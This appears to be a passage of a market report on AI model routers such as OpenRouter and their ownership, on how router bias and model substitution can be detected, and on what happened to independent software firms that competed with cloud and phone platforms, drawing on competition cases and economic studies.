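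Stripe may gain bargaining power too. Franco Granda, a PitchBook analyst, said OpenRouter could give Stripe "some degree of power" over labs and cloud companies, according to Channel Insider's *Stripe Agrees to Acquire OpenRouter in Reported $7.5B Deal*. If Stripe negotiated a 5% discount on everything OpenRouter's customers buy and kept it, OpenRouter's revenue would roughly double. But if the discount varied between suppliers, keeping it instead of passing it on to customers would mean accepting the kind of payment that neutrality rules out.

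The sale is good evidence that integrated companies had not ruined OpenRouter's prospects by August 2026. It is much weaker evidence that routing is profitable by itself, because outsiders don't know how much of the price reflects Stripe's other products. The price fell from the nearly $10 billion discussed in talks, which could mean that Stripe became less confident or just that it bargained well.

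### Four kinds of owner

| Owner | Example | What it could gain from bias | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lab | Meta, if it sells Switchboard | Profit on its own models | Customers can see the conflict |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Profit on its own models and rent for its chips | It also earns money from other firms' models on its cloud |
| Payments company | Stripe, Ramp | Larger payment volumes and the goodwill of labs that are clients | It has no model to promote |
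| Independent | TrustedRouter | Commissions and fees on expensive models | It has no other business to fall back on |

A lab has the strongest motive to favor its own models, but it may also build a router for its own use. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that an incubator inside Meta is developing its own version of OpenRouter to cut costs. 董's *降低“AI成本”大势所趋！Meta要做“模型路由”，复刻OpenRouter* reports that the project is called Switchboard and scores each task's difficulty so that easy ones go to smaller models. Internal documents included complaints that Meta was paying top-model prices even for simple coding requests. While Meta is the only user, it bears the consequences of any bad choice, so there is no conflict of interest. The documents also include a proposal to release Switchboard to other companies, and Meta would then be choosing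 between its own Muse models and its rivals' models for them. Switchboard was at an early stage in July and was one of about 200 projects the incubator had approved, so it may never reach customers.

Cloud companies have mixed incentives. Microsoft earns something from most models on Azure, but it earns more if a request goes to its own model and nothing if the best choice is on another cloud. Nvidia has similarly mixed incentives as a chip supplier. It has released an open-source router, NeMo Switchyard, and claims that the router cut costs by 74% compared with using only a frontier model, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router*. Nvidia sells chips to most model developers and has little reason to favor any of them, but it would rather requests did not go to models running on Google's chips.

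TrustedRouter's position is simpler. The start-up offers more than 600 models, publishes its code and uses confidential computing, which keeps the router from reading customers' prompts, according to Axios' *AI startup TrustedRouter raises $1.25 million* (2026). Its founder, Joseph Perla, told a user who asked how it chooses a model that the customer sets both the model and the provider, according to Product Hunt's *TrustedRouter*. That leaves little room for bias, but it also means the customer makes most of the choices that a router is supposed to make.

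Small routers have trouble earning enough to stay independent. TrustedRouter told Axios in August that it had recently processed more than 1 billion tokens in a day, about a ten-thousandth of OpenRouter's volume. At OpenRouter's revenue per token, that would bring in about $44 a day. A company this small depends on investors, who usually want to sell eventually, so a lab or cloud company may own it a few years after a customer chooses it for its independence.

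A foundation now holds Agent Router, an open-source gateway formerly called Envoy AI Gateway (Branscombe, 2026, *As demand for model routing intensifies, Agent Router is the open-source alternative*). A foundation is harder to buy than a company. Like LiteLLM, Agent Router can run on a customer's own servers, under the customer's rules.

Labs can also invest in firms that help customers spend less. Anthropic is one of Sapiom's backers, and Sapiom raised $35 million to cut the cost of running AI agents, including the bills that customers pay Anthropic (Dina, 2026, *Sapiom raises $35M to cut AI agent running costs*). Anthropic may expect cheaper agents to increase total use. A customer should still ask Sapiom what rights the investment carries.

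### Other middleware that changed hands

Middleware is software that sits between the model and the application. Several middleware firms were acquired in 2025 and 2026, and the results for customers varied.

| Firm and product | Buyer | What happened to outside customers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases, records of model training | CoreWeave, a cloud company (2025) | The service continued |
| Humanloop, tools for testing prompts | Anthropic hired its team (2025) | The service closed |
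| Neptune, records of model training | OpenAI (agreed December 2025) | The service closed |
| Langfuse, logs of AI applications | ClickHouse, a database company (2026) | The software stayed open source |
| Metronome, billing by usage | Stripe (2026) | The service continued |

In this small group, both firms that joined labs closed their services, while the infrastructure companies kept open the services they bought. Outside this group, OpenAI bought Statsig, a tool for testing software changes, in 2025 and kept it open to other customers. An infrastructure company usually buys a product to sell it, whereas a lab may want only the staff or the technology. The risk to customers that a lab will close a product may therefore be greater than the risk that the lab will bias it.

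### How to detect bias

The simplest check is a log that records, for each request, the customer's settings, the available options and their prices, and the router's choice. Since the router writes the log, the customer needs something to compare it with. If the customer uses its own accounts with model companies, they bill it directly, and it can compare those bills with the log. Sacra's *Routing Layer Becomes Trust Surface* describes another method, in which the router runs on protected hardware and issues a signed receipt for each choice. A receipt can prove that a particular program made the choice, but someone still has to read the program to see whether it is fair.

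A published rule makes bias much easier to detect. In 2025, OpenRouter's documentation described how it chose among hosts of the same model. By default, it set aside hosts with recent outages and favoured cheaper ones, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. If one reliable host charges $1 and another $2, the first should get 80% of requests. In a test of 1,000 requests, its count would seldom fall outside 775 to 825 by chance, so a count of 700 would need an explanation. State of AI says OpenRouter never published its routing weights. That criticism applies better to OpenRouter's automatic choice between different models, where no such simple formula gives the expected result.

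If a router doesn't publish its rule for choosing models, a customer can send it the same set of requests before and after an event that changes the owner's interests, such as a sale. Suppose the router used to send 25% of the requests to one lab and now sends it 30%. The customer would need about 1,250 requests in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. At 10 cents a request, the two rounds would cost $250. A larger share doesn't by itself show bias, because the lab may have cut its price or improved its model in the meantime. Scoring the answers as well would let the customer check whether the extra requests went to a model that was worse value by the customer's own measure.

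A router may also list one model while the host runs another, or a compressed copy of the right one. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each, and checks whether the two sets of text differ more than chance would explain. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published versions. Those 11 services did not necessarily cheat, since a host may compress a model openly or use different software.

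A host that wants to avoid detection can substitute another model in only a tenth of its answers, and the auditor then needs roughly 100 times as many samples. Will Cai and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that text-only tests are poor at detecting such partial substitution and mild compression of the model. The probabilities a model assigns to each token give stronger evidence, but many services do not reveal them. For a closed model, the auditor also has no trusted copy and must compare the host with the developer's own API.

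State of AI recommends that buyers ask for published routing criteria, control over the order of providers, auditable logs and data commitments that still apply if the router changes owner. A fixed monthly fee would also help, because OpenRouter would then earn nothing extra by choosing a more expensive model.

### European rules on self-preferencing

The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids designated "gatekeepers" to rank their own products above similar ones from other firms. Its definition of ranking includes services that present only one result, so the rule could in principle apply to a router that picks a single model. But the definition covers only certain services, including search engines, virtual assistants and marketplaces that connect businesses with consumers. It does not mention cloud computing, and most gateway customers are businesses. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating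 whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated as gatekeepers, but this rule might not apply to them even if they are.

OpenRouter is also too small for the usual gatekeeper test, which has a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. It had just over 10 million developers and companies worldwide in August 2026. A gatekeeper's virtual assistant would be a better target for these rules if it chose among several companies' models to answer consumers' questions.

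General competition law is broader in one respect, because it applies to any dominant company. In September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice upheld a €2.42 billion fine on Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results. As in the earlier cases, a complainant would first have to prove dominance. That would be difficult in OpenRouter's case, because few businesses that pay for AI use a routing platform.

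## What happened to independent firms on cloud and mobile platforms

Long before language models, software firms depended on suppliers that also competed with them. Amazon has rented out servers since 2006 and Apple has run its App Store since 2008, and both have launched products that compete with those of firms that depend on them. Some of the dependent firms now earn billions of dollars a year, while others sold cheaply or closed. Their history applies only to AI firms that depend on their suppliers in a similar way.

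### Features that decide whether a comparison holds

A platform is a service that other companies build on, such as a cloud or a phone's operating system. If customers can use several platforms at once, a firm shut out of one can still reach those customers through the others. A firm that earns a third of its revenue on each of three clouds loses at most a third of it if one cloud shuts the firm out, while an app with only iPhone users loses all of its revenue if Apple removes it.

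Platforms also differ in how easily they can block a firm. A cloud company rents out general-purpose servers and mostly lets customers decide what to run on them. Apple reviews every app in its store, and in most countries the store is still the only normal way to install an app on an iPhone.

The speed of change determines how long a platform's copy stays behind the original. Suppose a firm makes an important improvement every three months. A platform that takes a year to copy each one stays about four improvements behind, while a platform that takes one month is behind only a third of the time.

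A firm is also harder to replace if it has data or skills that the platform lacks. A platform can usually see which products sell well, but it may not know how to build them or support their users.

### Two firms that grew beside Amazon's own products

Snowflake sells a data warehouse, a database that companies use to analyse large amounts of data. It launched in 2015 on servers and storage rented from Amazon, which had sold its own data warehouse, Redshift, since 2013. Snowflake therefore bought its main input from a competitor, as a company that makes a coding tool does when it buys access to Claude from Anthropic.

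Snowflake's main technical advantage was keeping storage separate from computing. A customer could rent a lot of computing power for an hour's analysis and then switch it off without moving the data. Redshift originally combined the two in the same machines, so a customer that needed more storage also had to pay for more computing. Amazon first offered Redshift machines that let customers adjust the two separately in December 2019, more than four years after Snowflake's launch. By 2020 Snowflake also ran on Microsoft's and Google's clouds, so customers could keep it if they changed clouds.

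Snowflake's revenue reached $3.6 billion in the year to January 2025. Its gross margin had risen from 56% to about 67% in five years, even though it still paid the cloud companies' markup. It lost $1.3 billion that year because it spent heavily on research, sales and shares for employees.

Amazon had good reasons to keep supplying Snowflake, which in 2020 committed to spend at least $1.2 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. If Amazon had cut Snowflake off, some customers would have moved to Amazon's Redshift, but others would have gone to Google's BigQuery, and Amazon would have lost the computing revenue too. Under the incentive test for foreclosure, cutting off Snowflake would have been profitable only if a large share of its customers had moved to Redshift.

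Datadog sells software that monitors servers and applications. Amazon has offered its own monitoring service, CloudWatch, since 2009, a year before Datadog started. Datadog's customers install a small program on each server, wherever it runs, and see the results from all their clouds in one place. Amazon has little reason to build the best tool for monitoring servers at Microsoft or Google. In 2024, Datadog had revenue of $2.7 billion and a gross margin of about 80%.

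Like Datadog, an independent router covers suppliers that compete with each other. But Datadog's customers build up charts and alerts over years and would have to recreate them elsewhere, while a router's customers can often leave by changing the address their software sends requests to.

### Firms that changed their licences

Elastic, MongoDB and Redis had a different problem. They published their software as open source, so cloud companies could sell it as a service without paying them.

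Amazon began selling Elastic's search software, Elasticsearch, in this way in 2015. In January 2021 Elastic announced a new licence that stopped cloud companies from doing this with later versions. Amazon took the last version under the old licence and developed it separately as OpenSearch. Elastic's revenue grew from $608 million in the year to April 2021 to $1.48 billion in the year to April 2025. Annual growth slowed from 42% in the year of the licence change to an average of about 25% afterwards, but many software companies slowed in those years, so the figures don't show whether the new licence helped.

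MongoDB, a database company, changed its licence in October 2018, before Amazon had a competing product. Three months later, Amazon launched DocumentDB, which accepts many of MongoDB's commands but runs on Amazon's own code. MongoDB's revenue still grew from $267 million in the year to January 2019 to $2.0 billion in the year to January 2025. About 70% of that $2.0 billion came from Atlas, its own service, which customers can run on any of the three large clouds.

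Redis, which makes a fast database, did not restrict the licence for its main product until March 2024. Within days, the Linux Foundation started a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Amazon then priced its Valkey service 20–33% below its Redis service. Redis restored an open-source licence option in May 2025, as Elastic had done the year before. Redis doesn't publish its revenue, but investors valued it at more than $2 billion in 2021.

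Elastic and MongoDB show that a firm can keep growing after a cloud company sells a close substitute. Both already had many customers and ran their own cloud services, so they had something to sell besides the software. Redis's experience shows that a licence offers little protection once several large companies are willing to maintain a fork together.

### Firms that managed several clouds

RightScale, which started in 2006, is probably the closest match to an AI router. It gave customers one control panel and one programming interface for servers on several clouds, and it helped them compare costs. It had raised about $60 million when the software company Flexera bought it in September 2018 for an undisclosed price. Larger companies also bought several similar firms.

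| Firm | What it did | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliQr | Moved applications between clouds | Cisco (2016) | $260 million |
| RightScale | Managed servers on several clouds | Flexera (2018) | Undisclosed |
| CloudHealth | Tracked and reduced cloud bills | VMware (2018) | About $500 million, according to press reports |
| HashiCorp | Set up servers on any cloud from written instructions | IBM (2025) | $6.4 billion |

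HashiCorp's sale price was about 11 times its $583 million revenue for the year to January 2024. That was a good result for its founders, but investors had valued the company at about $14 billion when it went public in December 2021.

RightScale's 2018 survey found that 81% of large companies had a strategy of using several clouds, public or private. But many of them kept each application on one cloud and seldom moved it, so they had little use for a tool that made moving easier. The cloud companies also kept adding services with their own interfaces. RightScale had to support each new service separately or limit its customers to what the clouds had in common.

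### What the UK and EU inquiries found

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that less than 1% of customers switch cloud provider each year. Large customers often use more than one cloud but usually spend most of their money with a single provider. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5–10%. Amazon and Microsoft had both earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% too high, UK customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

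One obstacle to switching is the egress fee, a charge for moving data out of a cloud. At an illustrative 5 cents per gigabyte, moving a million gigabytes costs $50,000. A coding request with 40,000 tokens is only about 160 kilobytes, so sending it to a model on another cloud would cost less than a thousandth of a cent. Egress fees therefore matter much less to an AI router than they did to RightScale. The technical obstacles the CMA found, such as incompatible features and staff who know only one cloud, are also smaller for a customer that just wants to send text to another model.

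The CMA also found something close to a margin squeeze. Amazon and Google buy Microsoft software, such as Windows Server, to offer on their clouds. For some products, they can pay Microsoft more than it charges some of its own cloud customers. A rival would then lose money by matching Microsoft's price, even if it had no other costs. The CMA concluded that Microsoft's licensing weakened Amazon and Google. This suggests that even very large customers can have trouble negotiating with a supplier that competes with them.

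The CMA was less concerned about spending commitments. It decided that cloud providers can profitably compete against such commitments, and that the commitments do not harm competition in their current form. This offers only limited reassurance to independent AI gateways, because the CMA was considering competition between cloud companies. A cloud company can offer a customer hundreds of services in return for a commitment, while a gateway sells only one.

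Amazon and Microsoft have since made some concessions in Britain. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both will remove egress fees for customers switching providers and lower them for customers using several clouds. In March 2026 the CMA decided to monitor the results for six months instead of opening a formal investigation into the two clouds. But it had seen no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, and planned to open an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May.

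The EU went further in December 2026, when the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*. Neither cloud met the Act's usual thresholds for revenue and users, as The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) noted when the Commission sent its preliminary findings in June. The Commission relied instead on evidence such as the clouds' size and the difficulty of leaving them. It found that proprietary features make switching hard and that large investments in AI services reinforce customers' dependence.

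The two companies have six months to comply. A separate inquiry into whether the Act's obligations suit cloud computing is still open. The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026) reports that Ribera may expand the rules to make it easier for customers to use several competing clouds at once. Such rules would have been most useful to RightScale, but Flexera had bought it eight years earlier.

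### Apple's copies and commissions

Developers call it "Sherlocking" when Apple adds a feature that an outside app already offers. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) traces the name to Apple's search tool Sherlock, which took over the functions of an outside app called Watson.

Tile had been selling tags for finding lost keys for years when Apple launched its own, AirTag, in April 2021. AirTag could use a precise location chip in newer iPhones and a network of nearly a billion Apple devices. Tile complained to the US Congress that Apple had given its own product an unfair advantage. Seven months later, the family-safety company Life360 agreed to buy Tile for $205 million.

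Apple also charges a commission on digital purchases inside apps. The standard rate is 30%, but it falls to 15% for small developers and for subscriptions after a customer's first year. When Apple Music launched in 2015, it cost €9.99 a month in much of Europe, the same as Spotify. If Spotify sold a subscription through its iPhone app at that price, Apple would take about €3. Record companies and other rights holders receive roughly 70% of streaming revenue, or about €7, so nothing would be left for Spotify's costs. Spotify charged €12.99 in its iPhone app, which made it look more expensive than Apple Music, and later stopped selling subscriptions there.

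Apple's rules also prevented Spotify from telling users in its app that they could subscribe for less on its website. In March 2024 the European Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for this. By then Spotify had more than 230 million paying subscribers, many of whom had signed up outside Apple's store. Spotify had revenue of €15.7 billion in 2024 and made its first full-year profit.

Epic Games challenged Apple's commission in August 2020 by adding its own payment option to the iPhone version of *Fortnite*, and Apple removed the game. A US judge rejected most of Epic's antitrust case in 2021 but ordered Apple to let developers direct users to other ways to pay. Apple then charged up to 27% on those purchases, and in April 2025 the judge held it in contempt and banned the charge. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but said a complete ban on commissions went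 too far. *Fortnite* was missing from Apple's US store for almost five years. Epic could afford the lost revenue because it earned most of the game's revenue on consoles, but a small developer with only an iPhone app would have had to accept Apple's terms.

OpenRouter's 5.5% fee is far below Apple's standard commission because its customers can buy the same models elsewhere. Most people carry one phone, so a developer that leaves Apple's store loses access to iPhone users.

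The best-known case of a platform cutting off a rival app is that of Meerkat, which let Twitter users broadcast live video to their followers. According to *Friends or foes?*, a survey of research on platform owners, Meerkat vanished after Twitter bought a competing app, Periscope, and cut off Meerkat's access to information about who followed whom. Windsurf's case is similar, except that Windsurf could offer its users other companies' models, whereas Meerkat had no substitute for Twitter.

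### From famous cases to average effects

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often independent firms survive, because people mostly remember big successes and dramatic failures. Suppose 100 firms face a competing product from their platform. Five become very large, five fail publicly, and 90 close or sell cheaply with little attention. The success rate would be 50% among the ten famous firms but 5% among all 100.

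Some lesser-known contemporaries of Snowflake and Datadog were acquired. ParAccel licensed Amazon the technology behind Redshift, and Actian bought the company in April 2013, two months after Redshift became generally available. SolarWinds bought Librato, which sold monitoring software like Datadog's, for $40 million in 2015. These firms may have had other problems, so neither their acquisitions nor Snowflake's growth can prove whether Amazon caused harm.

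Economists avoid some of this bias by studying many firms at once. They often use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes at affected firms with changes at similar unaffected firms over the same period.

Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied how Android developers responded to the threat of competition from Google. Apple entered 31 app markets between 2007 and 2015, and Google entered 84% of the same markets, usually after Apple. A new Apple app therefore gave Android developers reason to expect one from Google. The study covers three Apple entries: flashlights, podcasts and a feature that locks a device to a single app.

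On average, developers reduced innovation on the threatened apps by 5.1% and raised those apps' prices by 1.8%. They shifted some effort to their other apps, which they updated 4% more often, and released 3–10% more new ones. Developers of popular apps instead increased innovation on the threatened apps by 7.8%. Wen and Zhu suggest that these developers wanted to be strong competitors if Google stayed out, or attractive acquisitions if it entered.

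Google Photos, which launched in May 2015, had a more positive effect. In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016) followed a random sample of Android apps for three months before and after the launch, using release notes to identify major updates. The final version, published in 2018, covers 6,620 apps and finds that affected ones became 9.6% more likely to release a major update. The launch seems to have drawn attention to photo apps in general, bringing other developers more users and feedback. The effect was stronger for large developers with several kinds of app.

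Leyden studied many more markets, examining 23 cases between 2016 and 2021 in which Apple released a separate app or built a competing feature into the iPhone's software. He compared iPhone apps with similar Android apps for nine months before and after Apple's entry. In individual markets, 68% of his estimates showed no statistically significant effect. On average, though, the share of apps that were free fell by 9.7 percentage points, from about 80%, and the average price rose by 70 cents, mainly because free apps started charging.

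When Apple entered by building the feature into its software, prices rose by $1.17 on average, but when it released a separate app, they rose by only 15 cents. Leyden argues this is because users have to find and download a separate app, whereas they get a built-in feature automatically and can't remove it. Gemini, which Google includes in every Workspace plan, is closer to a built-in feature.

Amazon's online shop provides evidence from outside software. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, collected data in June 2013 on 163,853 products that only third-party sellers offered. By April 2014, Amazon had begun selling 3% of them itself, mostly popular products with good reviews. Compared with matched products that Amazon still did not sell, these had about the same prices, $1.84 cheaper shipping and higher sales, so buyers probably gained.

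Outside sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to stop offering a product once Amazon began selling it. That is a modest increase, since more than 40% of sellers dropped their product even when Amazon didn't sell it. But sellers that had faced Amazon also cut their total range of products by 24.1% relative to sellers that had not. The 24.1% figure may overstate Amazon's effect, because the matching compared similar products and the sellers may have differed in ways that the data don't show.

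### Why the studies disagree

Wen and Zhu measured how developers responded to expected competition, before they could know whether Google's product would be good, while Foerderer's group measured the response to a popular product that had just launched with a lot of publicity. A built-in flashlight also does nearly everything a flashlight app does, whereas people can store their pictures in Google Photos and edit them in another app.

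The outcomes differ too. A developer may release a major update because it sees new opportunities or because it is desperate to keep up, and in neither case does the update show whether the developer made more money. Jamison, Tęcza and Wang (2023) found in *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* that Apple's new apps helped outside developers, while Google's reduced the number of people who used competing apps. Foerderer's result could still be right, since developers may release more updates while losing users, and Google Photos may have been unusual.

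Leyden's many null results don't all mean that Apple had no effect. The radio app market he studied contained only three iPhone apps and four Android ones, so he could have detected only a very large effect there. His price results also leave out apps that disappeared during the 18 months. He counted exits separately and found no significant increase, but keeping an abandoned app in the store costs a developer very little.

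Amazon's entry may have been harder on sellers because it offered the identical product. A reseller cannot improve the product it sells, whereas an app developer can add features that Apple lacks. By this reasoning, a company that hosts an unmodified open-weight model is more like a reseller, and a company that makes a coding tool is more like an app developer.

All of these studies follow firms for less than a year after the platform's entry, so they can't show whether fewer new firms start up over the long run because founders expect the platform to copy them.

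### How AI firms compare

The table gives rough ratings of how well each feature protects an independent firm. For routers and coding tools, the platforms are mainly the model companies. For model hosts, the platforms are the clouds that rent chips to them.

| Feature | Snowflake | Typical iPhone app | Router | Model host | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use several platforms | Medium | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |
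| The platform can't easily block the firm | Strong | Weak | Medium | Medium | Weak with closed models |
| The firm improves faster than the platform can copy | Strong | Medium | Weak | Medium | Medium |
| The firm has data or skills that the platform lacks | Strong | Medium | Weak | Medium | Medium |

Routers are strongest on the first feature and weakest on the last two. Nobody can withhold an open-weight model from a router, but services that offer direct access to OpenAI's models now need OpenAI's approval. Competitors can easily match a router's methods and its data on hosts. A router therefore resembles RightScale more than Datadog.

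Routers differ from RightScale, whose customers seldom moved an application once it was running. A router can choose again for every new task and earns a fee each time. The lowest price reported in the press for OpenRouter, more than $7 billion, is higher than every known price in the table of multi-cloud firms. This may be because customers switch more often through a router, or because Stripe paid too much.

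Model hosts look more like Snowflake. They rent computing from companies that sell competing services, and many can move work between clouds. Fireworks's gross margin of about 50% is also close to Snowflake's early margin of 56% in the year to January 2020. But Snowflake sold software that nobody else had, while free software performs almost as well as the hosts' own on standard models. So the comparison fits better for hosts whose customers run specialised models.

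Model hosts are in a similar position to Amazon's in the licence disputes. Baseten sells the output of models that Moonshot developed, much as Amazon sold Elastic's software, so a stricter licence on Moonshot's next model would hurt Baseten. A fork would help Baseten less than OpenSearch helped Amazon. Programmers can maintain a search engine for years, but an open-weight model may fall behind within months, and training a successor costs far more than fixing bugs. Amazon's agreement to share revenue from Kimi K3 with Moonshot suggests that developers of open models can already claim part of what hosts earn.

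Coding tools have more in common with phone apps, because the supplier can withdraw something that users want. But switching is easier for programmers, who can pick another model from a menu, than for phone owners, who have to buy a new phone and move their photos, messages and apps. Being cut off by one lab therefore does less damage to a coding tool, provided that another lab's model is nearly as good.

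An AI lab that makes its model better at everything may remove the need for an outside tool without trying to copy it. Apple, by contrast, has to decide to build a translation feature before it can threaten translation apps. Suppose a model can do 60 of a customer's 100 monthly tasks by itself and 80 with a $20 tool. The customer pays $1 for each task the tool adds. If the next model can do 92 by itself and 94 with the tool, the customer pays $10 for each added task.

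Better models can also create work for tool makers. A model that can work for days needs software to divide up the job, control access to files and check the results, which a tool maker could supply. But the lab that makes the model can build this software too, and its own coding tool gives it the same kind of user data that Cursor used to train models. A tool maker would have to find new features faster than the lab adds them, and a lab that releases several models a year gives it less time than Amazon gave Snowflake.

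Zhu and Liu's results suggest that tool makers can make themselves less attractive targets by selling products that need a lot of support. Amazon avoided such products. For each additional customer question that sellers answered per month, the odds that Amazon would start selling the product itself were about 10% lower. Tools for hospitals or law firms need similar work, such as connecting to old record systems and training staff. That work may protect them less from an AI company than from a retailer, because AI can do some of it, and Anthropic has already launched a legal product.
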